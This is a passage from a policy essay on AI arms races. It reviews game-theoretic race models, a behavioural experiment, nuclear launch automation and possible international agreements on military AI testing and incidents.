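Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that better intelligence about a rival can make a race more dangerous, though governments often assume it makes one safer. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise succeeds.

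Capabilities vary at random between zero and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1.5 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. Whether full information is worse than private information depends on the hostility between teams (e) and how much ability matters (μ). Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With full information and both e and μ at 1, going from two teams to five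 raises it from 67 to 83 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

P = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not hostility.) The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two equal states both choose full safety, and one then accepts a 20 per cent chance of disaster to gain 0.2 points. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If m is 10, it rises to 88 per cent, which makes the risk much more tempting.

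Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck has less effect on who wins. Public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless a race is very decisive. When luck matters a lot, a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, and one that learns it is close gains little by cutting corners. In one simulation, private information becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6.

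Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the American response to Soviet missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can start a build-up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from accepting less reliable ones, and the build-up continued after the United States discovered its mistake.

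They also assume that democracies place more weight than autocracies on avoiding a disaster, partly because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. If this is right, a state that would otherwise be strict about safety can end up with loose standards because of its opponent. But the assumption is doubtful for military technology, since the history of early deployment shows no clear pattern by type of government.

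The models disagree about close races because they treat safety differently. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more safety always means less speed, so a state with a close rival has a reason to give up some safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that learns more can deploy the same version more safely, and it is also better able to wait. A government deciding whether to share knowledge with a rival would need to know which model better fits its technology.

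### How people behave in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing another for a prize. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff.

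Participants who won or tied could also lose all their earnings from the game if they had made unsafe choices. The researchers calculated the chance of this loss by multiplying a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent by the share of rounds in which the participant had played unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of losing their earnings.

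The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

In the experiment, a rival's last move predicted whether a participant would make an unsafe choice. When two participants were level and one had just played safe, that participant's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. These patterns fit the idea that a cautious player may copy a reckless one, but the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

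The experiment also differs greatly from military decisions. Players in the online game risked only their earnings from it, and a setback affected only the player who suffered it. A government has advisers, allies and months to think, so it may decide more calmly than the players did, or it may have more to fear from falling behind.

### Where the models fit military AI badly

All three models assume that one state wins permanently. This assumption does not fit guided drones or targeting software, though it might fit a race to an AI so powerful that its owner could dominate every rival. A state that falls behind in drones or targeting software can later buy, copy or counter its rival's system. Russia and Ukraine both use guided drones, and neither has won the war with them.

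This greatly weakens the reason to gamble. If losing a round is only 5 per cent as bad as a disaster, e is 0.05, and even a state that is sure to lose without gambling should gamble only if winning is at least 19 times as likely as causing a disaster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI now disappear within months, citing DeepSeek as an example. If so, e is small for most uses. The argument is weaker in a war, since a few months can decide whether a city falls.

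Other assumptions also cause trouble:

- **The disaster is shared.** Most failures of military AI harm the state that uses it, its opponent's soldiers or nearby civilians. A lost drone is not a disaster for both governments.
- **A disaster is worse than losing.** For a cheap drone the order is reversed, because losing the aircraft matters much less than losing the battle. An army should then take many more chances than these models allow.
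- **States know the risks.** A government may not know how often its own system fails, especially if officers conceal failures or the weapon has never met a real enemy.
- **States do not learn from use.** In the models, deploying a system does not add to a state's knowledge of it. In practice, a government can field a system in a limited role, learn from it and withdraw it if it works badly.

The models are most useful for systems whose failure could start or widen a war between major powers. Nuclear forces are the clearest case.

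### Nuclear forces

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that states that doubt their ability to retaliate may accept riskier automation. A state whose missile submarines would survive any attack has time to check a warning, but one that could lose its missiles and leaders in the first few minutes has more to gain from a system that reacts quickly or can act without those leaders.

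Two governments that dislike accidents equally may accept different risks of accidental launch because they fear attack to different degrees. Suppose both consider an accidental launch exactly as bad as an enemy attack. If one thinks automation would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it should accept any risk of accidental launch below 0.5 per cent a year. Over 30 years, a 0.5 per cent yearly risk adds up to a 14 per cent chance of an accidental nuclear strike. If the other government's secure submarines already deter an attack so well that automation would cut the yearly chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it should accept only one-fiftieth of that yearly risk.

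One example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "dead hand". Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could order a response. By most accounts, they could switch the system on in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a protected bunker.

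Perimeter may have made an accidental war more likely, since a sensor fault combined with a broken communications link could have left the decision to isolated officers. But it may also have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to act on a warning that might be false, if they were sure that someone would retaliate after their deaths. The overall effect depends on how often warnings were wrong, how reliable the sensors were and what the officers would have done.

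Several governments have recently given assurances that people will stay in control of launch decisions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automated launch might still appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. They also warn that an enemy could manipulate an AI system used for these decisions, and that leaders might rely on it too much in a crisis.

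Some analysts expect AI to help find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that depends on those weapons might fear losing them and automate its response, even if its rival had automated only the search. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could easily defeat efforts to hide or protect them. But a government may act on its fear before anyone knows whether he is right.

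### Matching the rival's pace

A state can respond to a fast rival by deploying just as fast, as Hegseth's AI strategy recommends. The best argument for this is that careful testing is of little use if the state loses a war before the tests are finished. Waiting may be riskier than deploying early if the rival's weapon would be decisive, or if only combat can reveal the faults in the state's own weapon. Ukraine had good reason to field guided drones before it knew exactly how well they worked.

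Governments often misjudge their rivals. American scientists pressed ahead with the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. He said this in hindsight, and nobody in Washington could be sure of it in 1942. But officials can also use such uncertainty about a rival's progress to justify almost any loosening of standards.

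In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which involves rapid, competitive growth in military spending or forces. He worries more that governments will cut testing because they believe they are in a race. Each would then see the other's haste as proof of the race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

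In *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argues that technological superiority is not the same as security, because complex systems bring accidents, unexpected interactions and opportunities for sabotage. He cites more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the military was rapidly adopting new aircraft. A supporter of speed could reply that the United States won that war and needed its aircraft quickly. The example shows that rapid adoption can do great harm, but it does not show that waiting would have done less harm.

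If both states match each other's deployments perfectly, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons. Matching makes most sense when falling behind would do lasting damage and the state has good evidence that its rival is fielding a working system.

### Making strict testing faster

A state can also keep its reliability requirement and meet it sooner. In the fielding model, State A would have to improve its weapon 46 per cent faster to field it as early as State B without accepting more failures. Testing many copies at once, finding faults earlier and collecting test cases before the weapon is ready could all help.

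This approach is appealing because a state can pursue it whatever its rival does. If the rival turns out to be less advanced than it seemed, the state still has a better weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and calls the conflict between safety and innovation an illusion, because well-designed rules have often improved both. That is true of some rules, but the claim is too broad for weapons, because a trial that needs hundreds of failure-free attempts takes time and money even if it is designed efficiently.

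Faster testing also requires people and equipment. A government that cuts its testing staff while trying to test faster is likely to test less. Some evidence cannot be gathered quickly, such as how software behaves after months of updates or how an enemy will try to deceive it.

A testing office that becomes good at approving AI systems may also encourage commanders to ask for more dangerous ones, a problem known as risk compensation. Approving each system for a defined use would limit this, as would requiring new tests for each new use, although commanders in a war may ignore that requirement.

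### Agreeing limits

Two states that would both prefer a slower race can try to agree on one. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Keeping the bargain is in each state's interest, so they don't need a world government to enforce it. But when winning the race would bring large rewards, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

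The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounce them and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, is a partial precedent for limiting AI. AI is harder to limit, however. Inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is difficult to count and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. A drone that needs a person's approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

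A state that obeys a limit its rival secretly breaks could end up worse off than with no agreement. This is a strong objection to banning whole classes of software, but it matters less for rules about behaviour that both sides can see. In 2026 Horowitz proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. A useful precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Similar rules could cover how closely an uncrewed ship may approach another vessel, how it signals what it is doing and whom to call when it malfunctions. Neither side would have to reveal its code, and a violation would often be visible.

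Such an agreement would reduce the chance that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. In the race models, this lowers the probability that a failure leads to disaster. The agreement would not make the systems more reliable, and a government could abuse it by calling a deliberate provocation an accident.

Broader statements of principle are easier to sign but require less. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on governments to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding and sets no maximum failure rate. The best argument for it is that it gives officials in different countries a common list of good practices, which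 they would need before they could agree on anything stricter.

At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed a set of principles, according to Reuters, but the United States and China did not. An agreement among the other states can still influence what they buy and how they fight, but it does little to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

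The two governments have since opened their own channel for discussing AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that they would set up a line for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

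A hotline between China and the United States for reporting incidents could help in the minutes after a drone crosses a border or a system issues a false warning, but only if officers are willing to use it before they know the cause. That means admitting a possible failure to a rival. Chinese officers who fear punishment for bad news may hesitate, and American officers may worry about revealing a weakness. The two sides could practise with minor incidents first, when a mistaken or late call would do little harm.
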